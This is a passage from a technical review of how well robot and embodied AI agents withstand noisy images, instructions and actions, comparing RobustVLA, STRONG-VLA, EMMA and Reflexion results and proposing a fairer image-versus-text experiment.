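| Input noise, picked at random | 94.8 | 44.3 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Action errors only | 96.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| Input noise only, picked by the rule | 94.9 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
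| Both (RobustVLA) | 95.5 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 88.5 |

Training on action errors alone left average success with disturbed images almost unchanged, although success rose 20 points with dead pixels and fell 11 with shifted images. Training on input noise alone raised success with disturbed arm commands by four points, mostly because the model handled a constant offset better.

Guo and colleagues see such gains as evidence that robustness in one channel can benefit others. The effect is small compared with the gains on perturbations used in training. RobustVLA raised success with dead pixels, which were part of the training, by 73 points. Success when the arm was pushed, which was not part of the training, rose by only 3.7 points, from 37.1% to 40.8%.

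The instruction column is harder to explain. Neither kind of training helped there on its own, but the two together added nearly eight points. If each row comes from a single training run, variation between runs could account for part of this.

Noise picked at random improved the average result for images but cut the success rate with distracting instructions from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to a few easy perturbations at the expense of the rest.

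### Perturbations held out from training

Researchers can test whether a model has learned anything general by keeping some perturbations out of training and using them only in the test. Xie and colleagues did this in STRONG-VLA, training on 19 perturbations and holding out nine. For the first 50,000 steps, the model trained on damaged instructions and then on damaged images, with the severity rising gradually. It then trained on undamaged data for 8,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate, to recover its attention to fine detail.

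The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, calculated from the published change for each perturbation.

| Model | Trained text damage | Held-out text damage | Trained image damage | Held-out image damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | +20.7 | +11.0 | +4.2 | +0.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | +36.5 | +26.4 | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| π0 | +33.9 | +10.1 | +6.3 | +0.6 |

The gains on held-out text came largely from two perturbations, one that put a description of irrelevant objects before the instruction and one that put a description of the room there. In training, the models had practised ignoring misleading commands and gibberish in much the same place. How far the skill carried over depended on the model as well as on how similar the noise was. After the same kind of training, OpenVLA-OFT's success with a description of irrelevant objects rose from 2% to 64%, while π0's rose only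 from 3% to 23%.

The test by Xie and colleagues left almost no room for visual robustness to improve, so the last column is weak evidence for their view that it generalises poorly. The held-out image damage consisted of the same types of pixel noise as in training, redrawn for every frame, and barely affected the models even before the extra training. OpenVLA solved 68.6% of the tasks with it and 70.3% without. A harder test would have held out all cropping or all occlusion.

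Before extra training with random occlusion and random crops, OpenVLA solved 36% of the tasks under occlusion and 5% under crops. Afterwards, it solved 40% and 5.5%. Training with crops therefore doesn't guarantee success with them, although it raised OpenVLA-OFT's score from 82.5% to 89.5% and π0's from 73% to 84%.

Robustness to mild noise didn't carry over to strong noise of the same kind either. The trained OpenVLA solved 65% of the tasks under the standard level of Gaussian pixel noise. Under the stronger setting that Guo and colleagues used, it solved 1%, while their own version of OpenVLA solved 60.9%. With colour changes, STRONG-VLA did better, solving 69.3% against 38.1%. The scores for the rival methods in this comparison exactly match those of Guo and colleagues, so Xie and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the models again. Because of this, only large gaps like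 these are informative.

Scores can differ widely even between perturbations with the same name. OpenVLA-OFT solved 94.5% of the tasks under random occlusion here before any extra training, but only 41.5% in LIBERO-MOR with a tenth of the image covered. The masks, model versions and test software all differ between the two tests.

Splitting training into two stages helps modestly. When clean and damaged data were mixed in one stage, OpenVLA scored about three points lower for text and one point or less lower for images. Xie and colleagues argue that clean and damaged data pull the model in conflicting directions, citing a cosine similarity of 0.09 between the changes that clean data and damaged text would make to the original model. But a value near zero means that the two changes are almost unrelated, and conflicting changes would give a negative value.

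### When noisy training helps in clean tests

Training with noise can also improve an agent's performance when there is no noise. *Learning to Act under Noise* reports this for language models that handle customer service, food delivery and travel bookings by calling software tools. These agents aren't embodied, but some of the tool outputs in their training contained false information, as in the ALFWorld text test. Other outputs were error messages, were cut short or included irrelevant details, and some simulated users were vague or changed their minds.

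At most half of the practice attempts contained noise. The training program made the noise more frequent and more severe only when the agent's success rate with noise was within five percentage points of its rate without noise. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of this training and the same reinforcement learning method on clean attempts only, averaged over six kinds of task.

| Model | Practice attempts | Clean tests | Noisy tests |
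|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All clean | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Partly noisy | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | All clean | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Partly noisy | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The improvement in clean tests is small but appears in all six kinds of task for both models. The researchers suggest that the added difficulty of noise teaches agents to recover from errors and resolve ambiguities. The larger gains in the noisy tests are weaker evidence of general robustness, because the test noise came from the same two sources as the training noise, users and tools. Several of the researchers also helped create the noisy tests.

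The share of practice attempts that contained noise mattered a great deal. When all of them did, Qwen3-8B solved only 14.8% of the clean food-delivery tasks, compared with 21.3% after clean practice and 13.8% with no practice.

Robot models show no consistent benefit of this kind. RobustVLA's clean score was half a point below π0's. STRONG-VLA's training lowered the clean scores of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT by a point or less and raised π0's by 2.8 points.

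### Did EMMA train on cropped images?

If EMMA was trained on random crops, its noise test was easier than Reflexion's, since Reflexion had no comparable exposure to random words. Yang and colleagues write that they used the standard training and evaluation procedures of LAVIS, a software library for vision-language models, and don't mention cropping. EMMA may well have seen crops, because random crop-and-resize is a common way to get more varied training examples from the same pictures. But using LAVIS doesn't establish this, since a library can offer several ways to prepare images and users can change the defaults.

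The setup instructions in *Emma Alfworld*, the paper's code repository, install LAVIS from the repository's own folder, and that copy may differ from the public version. Settling the question would require reading the image settings in the copy and confirming that EMMA's training used them.

The answer would affect how to read the published graph. If the training crops kept between half and all of the image's area, for example, EMMA would have been trained on crops like those at test noise rates up to 0.5 (by area), but not on stronger ones. A sudden drop in success just above 0.5 would then suggest that this training explained some of the stability at lower rates.

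Training on cropped images could also teach EMMA to name objects that aren't in the image. This would happen if a crop removed the apple from a demonstration but left the command "take apple 1" in place. In the noise test, such guesses would sometimes be right.

EMMA's frozen image encoder may also have seen crops during InstructBLIP's original training, so training a second EMMA without crops might remove only part of its advantage. It is easier to give Reflexion some practice too, by adding a few examples to its prompt in which an agent reads a corrupted line and checks it again.

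### Tests on physical robots

Guo and colleagues also tested their method on a real arm with two cameras and four tasks, such as picking up a bowl and placing bread on a plate. Each model learned each task from 25 demonstrations and then solved it every time under normal conditions. The researchers shone a neon light on the scene, added irrelevant objects, disturbed the motor calibration and interfered with the data connection to the arm. They also gave spoken instructions with dialect words or unusual word order, which speech recognition software turned into text. Each model made ten attempts per task and channel, 160 in total.

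In real-robot tests, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's, compared with 14 points in simulation. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the small number of demonstrations, which left π0 with little experience of anything unusual. More demonstrations narrowed the gap. On the first task, π0 rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65% with 100, while RobustVLA rose from 92.5% to 95%. These results are the best evidence that training with simulated noise can help against physical disturbances, although the benefit was much larger than in simulation.

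The camera images were the exception. The researchers altered them with the same software perturbations as in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how the arm would cope with a damaged or dirty camera.

Xie and colleagues ran a smaller trial on another robot arm, with ten attempts per task and condition. When the instruction contained misleading or meaningless text, the trained model put a carrot into a bowl in all 20 attempts, and the original model in none. With the same text, the trained model put a cube on a plate in four of 20 attempts, and the original in two. Robustness to the text thus hardly carried over from one simple task to another on the same robot. With colour changes, rotation and pixel noise, the trained model succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts across both tasks, and the original in 29.

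Real users also change instructions without corrupting the text. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) left out details they considered unnecessary, and a real robot arm's successes fell from five in ten attempts to one in ten. Random words and typing errors do not imitate this kind of omission.

### Dirty lenses, blocked cameras and failed detectors

Dirt on a lens usually blurs part of the image instead of removing it, and it scatters light from lamps and windows. A random crop reproduces neither effect. Preparing an agent for crops may even make it worse at handling dirt. In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, varied training images helped a navigation agent cope with a narrow view but made it perform worse under simulated dirt.

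A blocked camera removes a whole view at once, so success with a crop that keeps half of the picture is a poor predictor of how a robot will cope with this. The real arm in *LIBERO-VPro* failed every time a camera was blocked. Testers can imitate this fault accurately by blacking out one camera from a random moment onwards.

If an object detector stops working altogether, a text agent receives an empty list of objects, so a blank control is the closest imitation. If the detector keeps running but misnames objects, a tester can record its output in a few rooms and replay it to the agent. This reproduces the detector's own errors better than random token replacement does.

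## Whether visual agents are more robust than text agents

In the 2023 experiment, EMMA coped better with random crops than Reflexion did with random words. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that VLM agents withstand noise better than LLM agents. Their argument relies on four premises:

1. Equal noise rates put equal strain on both agents.
2. The agents differ in little except the form of their observations.
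3. Crops and replaced words resemble the faults that each agent would meet in a real house.
4. EMMA's image encoder explains why it did better.

If the image cropping and text corruption were not equally severe, or the agents differ in other important ways, the gap between VLM and text agents could have nothing to do with images and text. Whether the cropping and corruption resemble real faults matters only for predictions about robots outside the simulator. The explanation for the gap could be wrong even if VLM agents are more robust.

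### Equal rates and equal strain

With a shared noise rate, researchers can't tune the noise separately for each agent to favour their own. But a shared rate still favours EMMA, because token replacement removes the needed object more often than cropping does at the same rate.

The claim could still hold despite this objection if EMMA's advantage is large enough. At a token rate of 0.1, "mug 1" stays intact 81% of the time. The middle of an image stays intact equally often when about 78% of the area is cropped away. A fair test would therefore compare Reflexion at a rate of 0.1 with EMMA at 0.78. If EMMA still kept a larger share of its success rate on clean inputs, unequal severity would be unlikely to explain the gap. Readers could check this if Yang and colleagues tested crops that severe and published their crop sizes and success rates.

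### Differences between EMMA and Reflexion

EMMA and Reflexion attempt the same 134 tasks with the same typed commands, and their success rates on clean inputs differ by only nine percentage points. They are very different in most other respects.

| | EMMA | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for ALFWorld | 15,247 demonstrations, then 12 rounds of corrected practice | Worked examples in the prompt |
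| Language model | Vicuna-7B | Not named |
| Memory of earlier steps | None | A text log |
| Memory of earlier attempts | None | Written reflections |
| Attempts at each test task | Apparently one | Several without noise, unknown with noise |

In defence of the comparison, some of these differences should help Reflexion. Suppose an agent solves 54% of tasks per attempt, as ReAct did, and its attempts are independent. Within three attempts, it solves 90% (1 − 0.46³). If noise lowers its success rate per attempt to 30%, it solves 66% within three attempts (1 − 0.7³). It then keeps 73% of its original success rate, compared with 56% for a single attempt. Retries should therefore have made Reflexion look more robust, unless the noise test allowed only one attempt or the reflections repeated corrupted facts.

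EMMA was better prepared than Reflexion. Its first training stage alone made six passes over 178,585 pairs of images and commands. Reflexion's language model had no such training and had to process corrupted sentences in a format shown only in its prompt.

Training and memory can change success rates as much as switching between images and text does. RoboAgent's success on the image tasks rose from 45% to 73% when Xu and colleagues added examples from its own attempts to the training data. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen3 solved 61% of the text tasks as a ReAct agent and 97% when a program organised its past observations into a graph. Both comparisons kept the form of the observation the same, but they used clean inputs, so they don't measure robustness.

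Yang and colleagues also report results for GPT-BUTLER, a small text agent based on GPT-2 whose training was closer to EMMA's. It learned from demonstrations and then from data collected online. It solved 69% of the tasks with template instructions and 31% with human-written ones, while Reflexion fell only from 91% to 78%. Training a text agent on ALFWorld could therefore make it more fragile if all its training text follows the same templates. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 is also much weaker than the models Reflexion uses. Still, giving a visual agent and a text agent the same amount of training wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

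### Who writes the text in a real house?

It was reasonable for Yang and colleagues to test a text agent with some wrong words, because a household robot's recognition software makes mistakes even when the camera works perfectly.

But that software needs a camera image. If dirt or a bad camera angle hides the apple, EMMA can't see it, and the software can't list it for Reflexion. In the ALFWorld test, however, each agent's input had a separate kind of damage, and the damage to Reflexion's input was unrelated to anything a camera might do.

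Information theory gives VLM agents an advantage in principle. Let s be the state of the room, o the image, and c a description that software writes from that image alone. Then

I(s; c) ≤ I(s; o),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. This rule, called the data processing inequality, means that a description can lose facts about the room but can't add any. An agent that makes perfect use of the image therefore never does worse than one that reads only the description. Real models don't make perfect use of images, and a short list of objects may be easier for them to act on.

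The clean scores aren't directly comparable either, because EMMA's already reflects recognition errors and Reflexion's doesn't. Putting some wrong words in Reflexion's text would only give it a problem that EMMA always has. To predict which agent would complete more tasks in a house with a good camera, it makes more sense to compare Reflexion under realistic recognition errors with EMMA under no added noise.

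### The encoder as an explanation

The explanation based on the image encoder has some support, since vision transformers like EMMA's often recognise objects with much of the picture missing.

A single model can also be more sensitive to damaged text than to damaged images. In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026), two versions of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision lost far more performance from the mildest text corruption than from the strongest image corruption. Testing both kinds of corruption on the same model avoids the differences between two separate agents, but it doesn't show whether the corruptions were equally severe, because severity levels for text and images have no common unit.

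The results for *EMAC+* suggest that the encoder doesn't fully explain robustness. *EMAC+* reports that its agent resists noise better than EMMA, which has the same encoder, and credits the agent's planner. If that is right, part of an agent's robustness comes from what it does after a mistake. EMMA may also have seen cropped images in training, which would help even if its encoder were ordinary.

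To test the explanation, researchers could give EMMA a different encoder, retrain the linear layer, and repeat the crops with the same language model. That would be a better test than measuring how much a crop changes the encoder's output, which wouldn't be conclusive because an agent can fail after a small change or succeed despite a large one. Makowski and colleagues found, for example, that blurring CorrectNav's earlier images substantially changed its chosen actions, yet it remained the most successful of the four navigation agents when only the current image was sharp.

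In the 2023 experiment, one trained VLM agent handled cropped images better than one prompted LLM agent handled random words. This result is too narrow to show whether visual agents are generally more robust than text agents.

### The same scenes as pictures and as lists

Other researchers have varied the form of the observation while keeping the model the same. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, gave three models the same scenes in four forms:

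- the picture alone
- the picture with a list of objects that the model itself had extracted from it
- the picture with a correct list from the game or simulator
- the correct list alone

Each list contains the objects' names and positions. The models played three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders) and the first-person shooter VizDoom. They also collected food in a kitchen in AI2-THOR, the simulator that renders ALFWorld's rooms. The table shows kills in VizDoom and total reward in AI2-THOR.

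| Environment | Model | Picture | Picture and own list | Picture and correct list | Correct list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizDoom | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| VizDoom | GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| VizDoom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| AI2-THOR | Claude 4 Sonnet | −1 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| AI2-THOR | GPT-4o | 7 | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| AI2-THOR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 10 | −3 |

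Adding a correct list to the picture raised the score for all three models in all five environments. Adding the model's own list helped Claude in all five environments, but GPT-4o and Gemini in only two each. In Space Invaders, GPT-4o's score fell from 130 to 65 when it received its own list along with the picture.

The accuracy of the lists probably explains much of this. Baghel and Chopra scored them from 0 to 1, counting both missed and invented objects as errors. On a set of difficult Atari frames, Claude's lists scored 0.72, Gemini's 0.19 and GPT-4o's 0.12. A false list could mislead a model even when it also had the correct picture. Claude improved even though its list contained nothing it couldn't have found in the picture, so it evidently acted better on facts it had first written down.

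Baghel and Chopra conclude that visual context is essential, since every model did worse with the correct list alone than with both the list and the picture. But to compare visual and text agents, we need the scores for the picture alone and the list alone. Models did better with the picture in eight cases and with the list in five, and the scores tied in two. Claude never did better with the picture. Each result comes from only two runs, and the models had no memory of earlier frames.

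### Noise in the lists

Baghel and Chopra also added random errors to the objects' listed positions, drawing new errors for every object in every frame. The standard deviation of the errors ranged from 10% to 40% of the frame's width and height. Each score is an average of ten runs.

| Game | Model | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
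| Breakout | GPT-4o | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Space Invaders | Claude 4 Sonnet | 53 | 57 | 57 | 88 | 52 |
| Space Invaders | GPT-4o | 86 | 43 | 69 | 66 | 62 |

In Breakout, the player has to move a paddle under a falling ball. An error of 10% of the screen width is 16 pixels in the original game, the full width of the paddle, so even the mildest noise could make the model miss. In Space Invaders, there are so many targets that random shots often hit something, which may be why the scores don't fall steadily.

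These results show that false text can harm an agent and that the harm depends on how much precision the task needs. Baghel and Chopra applied no comparable noise to the images, so the results don't show that text is more fragile than images.

Their test of image size shows how a poor image leads to poor text. Claude's lists scored 0.31 at the games' original size of 160 by 210 pixels and 0.68 when the researchers enlarged the frames to 1280 by 720, although the enlargement added no detail. A text agent that relied on Claude's lists would have received much worse text from the small frames. The result also suggests that the enlargement in crop-and-resize can help a model recognise what is left in the picture.

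### Keeping the model fixed

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) kept each model fixed and changed how its prompt represented the situation. The paper tested four vision-language models with a text description, the same text with a picture, or the same text with a map that the model drew with typed characters. The tasks were the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a grid game called Messenger and five BabyAI tasks, in which an agent follows instructions in a simple grid world.

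Adding the picture raised the score in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and task, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in nine. The average gain was less than two points on a scale of 100, so images added little when the text already described the situation. Wong and colleagues didn't test any model with the picture alone or with either input damaged, so their results don't measure robustness.

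The maps had a larger effect on some models. On a BabyAI task that involves picking up an object, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 24 with text alone and 68 when it also drew its own map. When the researchers supplied a perfect map instead, it scored only 16. Wong and colleagues conclude that drawing a map helps because it makes the model work through the positions step by step, though they add that the layout of the supplied map may have been unfamiliar. An agent that describes an image before acting could benefit in the same way, even if its description adds no new information.

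They also found that scores varied widely between text formats. On Tower of Hanoi, the language model Llama 3.3 70B scored 67 when sentences described the disks, 27 with a structured list and 22 with a grid of numbers, although all three gave the same facts. Results for one text format are therefore weak evidence about text agents in general.

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger contrast between text and images by giving the same models four puzzles, each either as a picture or as a drawing made of typed characters. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with the characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the characters on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the other two. On a matchstick-equation puzzle, all the models did better with the picture, probably because digits drawn out of characters are hard to read.

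These studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so the effect sizes may have changed. But they show that whether image or text observations work better depends on the model, the task and how the text is written.

### RoboAgent with images and with text

RoboAgent directly compares image and text input in ALFWorld. Xu and colleagues ran the same trained model in both versions without further training. It solved 77.6% of the 134 unseen tasks from images and 94.0% from text, a difference of 22 tasks.

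RoboAgent's planning component, the scheduler, works from text in both versions. In the image version, it queries the model about whether an object such as a mug is in view, and the model processes the picture and returns the answer as text. In the text version, a program checks whether the object's name is in the latest list. The 16-point gap therefore comes mostly from having to recognise objects and their condition in pictures, and Xu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

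Xu and colleagues didn't damage the observations, so the gap doesn't show which version is more robust. RoboAgent would be useful for testing this because both versions use the same trained model. The last stage of its training also included false reports that an object was missing or an action had failed, which may have taught the scheduler to search again. But the text version would have to be changed so that the model reads the text itself, because a program that looks for the exact word "mug" can't recognise "myg", whereas a language model often can.

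### A fairer experiment

A fair comparison would use one model that accepts both images and text, but current work often uses a different model for each. *MCTS-EP* (2025), for example, trains Llama-3.1-8B for the text version of ALFWorld and Qwen2-VL-7B for the image version. Comparing those two agents would mix the effect of the observation with that of the model.

The tester would damage the camera image first and then run the model in several versions.

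| Version | What the model receives when it chooses an action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The damaged image | Tests the visual agent |
| Description | Only the text that the same model wrote from the damaged image | Tests the text agent as it would work in a real house |
| Image and description | Both | Shows whether writing a description helps by itself |
| Correct text | The simulator's exact sentences | Shows how well the model plans without recognition errors |

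*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) uses a similar setup to plan from images. Some versions first write a caption or a structured list of objects and relations, while another writes the plan directly. The ALFWorld experiment would also damage the images and let the agent act step by step.

The image and description versions should have the same training, and the simplest choice is no special training. If the models need demonstrations, the tester can record each episode once, then give one version the images and the other descriptions of those images. Both should then have the same amount of practice with damaged observations.

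Both versions should also remember the same number of earlier steps and have the same number of attempts. In *VisGym*, models generally did best with about four turns of history and worse with unlimited history, so a long history could be a handicap. The history should contain the damaged observations the agent received, with no clean copies.

According to Xu and colleagues, some earlier tests of visual agents in ALFWorld supplied text after each action, which could include a list of newly visible objects. In a cropping test, such a list would reveal what the crop had removed. The agents should therefore learn only whether an action was possible, and they shouldn't receive a list of actions that names nearby objects. Wei and colleagues likewise removed ALFWorld's text descriptions from their visual agents' observations.

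### Matching the damage

Damaging the image before the model describes it solves most of the problem of one agent's input being damaged more than the other's. If the visual agent and the text agent stand at the same table and receive the same crop, they lose the same part of the scene. Anything the description then leaves out is a real weakness of the text agent, so the test should count it.

The match is less exact once the agents take different actions, because they may then be looking at different places. The tester should use the same sequence of crop positions for both and record how often the target object stays in view. One agent might keep the object in view more often because it went to better places, which would be part of its skill, or because it had luckier crops, which would even out over more runs.

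Random word replacement could remain as a separate test of recognition errors or faulty data connections. Even at a matched rate, wrong words add false information that crops don't, so this test should count for less in a comparison of images and text.

The blank controls should cover both missing and false information. The tester would replace the image with a black one in some runs and a picture of another room in others. The text agent would get an empty description or an unrelated one. Morgan and colleagues did much the same with a robot's instructions, removing them in one test and replacing them with random words or another task's instruction in others. A high score under noise would mean little if an agent did equally well with a black image, just as robustness to reworded instructions meant little in *LIBERO plus*.

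The test would also need many more than 134 tasks. With 134, the difference between two agents' losses can have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 1,050 tasks, though paired runs would lower that number.

### Results that would support the claim

If the original claim is right, damaging the image will lower the image version's success rate less than the description version's. The invented success rates below show three possible outcomes, all with the same severity of cropping.

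| Outcome | Image version, clean | Image version, cropped | Description version, clean | Description version, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 78% | 62% | 74% | 45% |
| No difference | 78% | 62% | 74% | 59% |
| Contradicts the claim | 78% | 48% | 74% | 61% |

In the first outcome, the image version keeps 79% of its clean success rate and the description version keeps 61%. This would be good evidence for the claim if the same pattern appeared with several models and with other image damage, such as masking and blur, and if both versions did badly in the blank controls. If the version with both the image and the description did as well as the image version, the text agent's main problem would be that it can't go back to the picture. If it did as badly as the description version, false descriptions would be misleading the model even when it could check them, as GPT-4o's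 own lists seem to have done in Space Invaders.

In the second outcome, both versions keep about 80%. In that case, the gap between EMMA and Reflexion probably came from the agents or from how Yang and colleagues damaged the text. The third outcome is also possible because a model may handle a damaged picture better if it first writes down what it can still see.

Even the first outcome wouldn't confirm that the encoder filters out noise. Testing that would mean giving both versions a less robust encoder that recognizes clean images equally well, while keeping the language model the same. The description version would need the new encoder too because it also begins with an image. The image version's advantage would then have to shrink. If cropping instead hurt both versions more than before, by the same amount, the encoder would matter for robustness in general but wouldn't explain why visual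 agents do better than text agents.
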